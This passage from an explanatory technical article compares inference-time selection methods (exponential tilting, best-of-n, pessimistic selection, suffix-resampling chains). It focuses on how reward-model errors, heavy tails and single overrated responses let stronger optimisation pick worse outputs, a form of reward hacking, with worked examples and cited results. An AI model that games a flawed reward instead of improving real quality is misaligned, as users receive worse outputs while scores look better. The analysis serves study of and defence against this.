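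Current reward models may not behave like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. For Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that this reward model would score highly. Outputting the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find worse cases.

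They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. This agrees with the normal case above, but it does not explain the 2023 report by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error depends on quality. For instance, the features that earn a response an undeserved score may also make it worse.

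Errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from the same paper, quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's errors have variance 4 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. If a user accepts only responses that score above a threshold and keeps raising it, average quality goes back to 0, because nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre responses with large errors. With the exponential tilt, average quality instead approaches 1 as β shrinks, though it would have kept growing if the errors were independent of quality.

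### One badly overrated response

The two-token example shows how the size of a reward error matters. The rewards are the same as before, with r/β equal to 0 for Aa and Ba, 1 for Ab and 3 for Bb, but now Ab is the only good response and Bb's high reward is an error. The table includes the pessimistic target of Huang and colleagues, in which weights grow linearly with the reward.

| Sampler | Ab (good) | Bb (overrated) |
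|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45% | 5% |
| Tilted distribution, original β | 45% | 37% |
| Tilted distribution, 1.9 times the original β | 51% | 16% |
| Best-of-4 | 75% | 19% |
| Best-of-64 | 4% | 96% |
| Pessimistic target, original β | 63% | 17% |
| Pessimistic target, 0.6 times the original β | 75% | 25% |

At the original β, a perfect sampler is no better than a single draw from the base model. Even the best β for the tilt, shown in the third row, does much worse than best-of-4. But best-of-n is also the method that fails most completely when the user chooses n badly.

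Tilting does better if the reward model overrates Bb only slightly. If r/β for Bb is 1.01, just above the value for Ab, the tilted distribution at the original β gives Ab 66% and Bb 7%. Best-of-64 still returns Bb 96% of the time, because it uses only the order of the scores. Exponential tilting therefore works better when the reward has many small errors, and best-of-n with a moderate n works better when there are a few very large ones.

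Limiting the reward reduces the damage from enormous errors. With r/β capped at 2, the tilt gives Ab 58% instead of 45%. Replacing each reward by its percentile among base-model responses has a similar effect and doesn't require guessing a cap. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting rewards can introduce errors when large values are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

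### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that grows in proportion to C, here the average of π/p under π. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε, its average error over responses from π can be as large as √C · ε, up to a constant. The penalty therefore discourages distributions for which the reward could be badly wrong.

The KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the ratio, so it restrains large ratios less. For normal rewards, the tilted distribution has an average coverage of C = exp(σ²/β²). With σ = 1, this is about 13 at β = 0.62 and about 17,000 at β = 0.32. Best-of-1,024 has roughly the same typical reward as the tilt at β = 0.32, but its average coverage is 512. By this worst-case measure, the tilt is much more exposed to errors than best-of-1,024.

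With enough draws, the true quality from the pessimistic method falls short of a comparison distribution with coverage C by at most the order of

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

None of these terms grows with the number of draws, whereas best-of-n has a term that grows as √n · ε. The guarantee is a lower bound on quality, so quality that starts above the bound can still decline towards it. If β is too small, the last term becomes large and the bound is low.

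Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192 on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model, using the smallest and largest of four reward models.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion parameters) | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

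Pessimism prevented a loss with the weak reward model and made little difference with the strong one. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n in this table. They say many of the differences across tasks are not statistically significant, and suspect this is because answers are either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal in that case.

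Their sampler uses independent draws, but suffix resampling can have the same target. The base model's probabilities cancel as before, and the acceptance probability becomes

α = min{ 1, max(0, r(new) − λ) / (r(old) − λ) · |old|/|new| }

where λ is a threshold estimated from base-model draws and the chain starts at a response that scores above it. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Faria and Smith tested this combination.

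### How should a user choose β?

If the errors are independent and normal, the best estimate of a response's quality is only σq²/σ² times as far from the average as its measured reward. A user who would choose β₀ with a perfect reward should therefore use β₀ · σ²/σq², which is 2β₀ when half the variance is error.

The user usually does not know the error variance, so they need some trustworthy labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* proposes a one-time calibration on responses with both measured and true scores. The true scores may come from a language model judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. To estimate quality under the tilted distribution, the user can label a set of base-model responses and average their quality with weights exp(r/β), then repeat this for many values of β without generating new responses.

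This works only for mild tilts. With normal rewards and σ = 1, the effective sample size is about 1/13 of the number of draws at β = 0.62 and about 1/17,000 at β = 0.32. For stronger tilts, the user can label states from a chain and check whether quality and reward are still positively correlated among them. If they are not, β is already too small.

Rewards also vary more for some prompts than for others. At a fixed β, doubling σ quadruples the KL divergence, so the target distribution may be close to the base model for one prompt and far from it for another. Making β proportional to each prompt's σ keeps the divergence roughly constant, and the user can estimate σ from a few base-model responses.

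Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half its candidates on 128 training problems. The acceptance rate doesn't measure true quality, so a useless reward model that assigned each response a fixed random score could lead to the same β as an excellent one.

A 50% acceptance rate may also imply a fairly mild tilt. Suppose rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, all responses have the same length, and every part of a response contributes independently and equally to the variance of its reward. A converged chain with uniform cuts then accepts half its candidates when σ is about 1.5β. This tilt raises the average reward by 1.5 standard deviations, about as much as best-of-9. Real rewards don't fit these assumptions exactly, and other benchmarks may have a different spread at the same β. But if the estimate is roughly right, comparing QAlign with best-of-1,024 mostly compares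 a mild tilt with a strong one. QAlign also votes over its samples, which reduces the influence of any single overrated response.

### When the chain stays near the base model

A fixed target does not ensure that quality keeps improving with more steps. In the two-token example with the overrated Bb, suppose a suffix-resampling chain starts from a base-model response and uses the original β. Its chance of being at Ab, the good response, is as follows.

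| Steps taken | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Ab | 45% | 62% | 55% | 49% | 45% | 45% |

The chain soon moves from Aa to Ab, because it only has to redraw the second letter. Finding Bb takes longer. A user who stopped after three steps would conclude that the method works well despite the flawed reward, but every later step makes the output worse. Quality falls only to that of the target distribution, whereas best-of-n's chance of returning Ab goes to zero as n grows.

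Rohatgi and colleagues use an identity which implies that an unconverged chain always falls short of the maximum J, where J is the average reward minus the KL penalty. But J uses the measured reward, so when that reward is wrong, an unconverged chain can have a lower J than a converged one and still produce better text.

Stopping early may be a reasonable precaution, but the number of steps then needs tuning on true quality, just as n does. It also protects against the reward model's errors only to the extent that overrated responses are hard to reach. If the reward model overrates a particular closing sentence, stopping early gives no protection, because suffix resampling revises endings easily.

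A user can test whether a chain's robustness comes from its target by running it from both an ordinary response and the winner of a large best-of-n. Once both chains have converged, their outputs should have the same average quality. If the chain started from the best-of-n winner keeps producing worse text, at least one chain is still far from its target, and the results from the ordinary start may be good only because that chain has barely moved.
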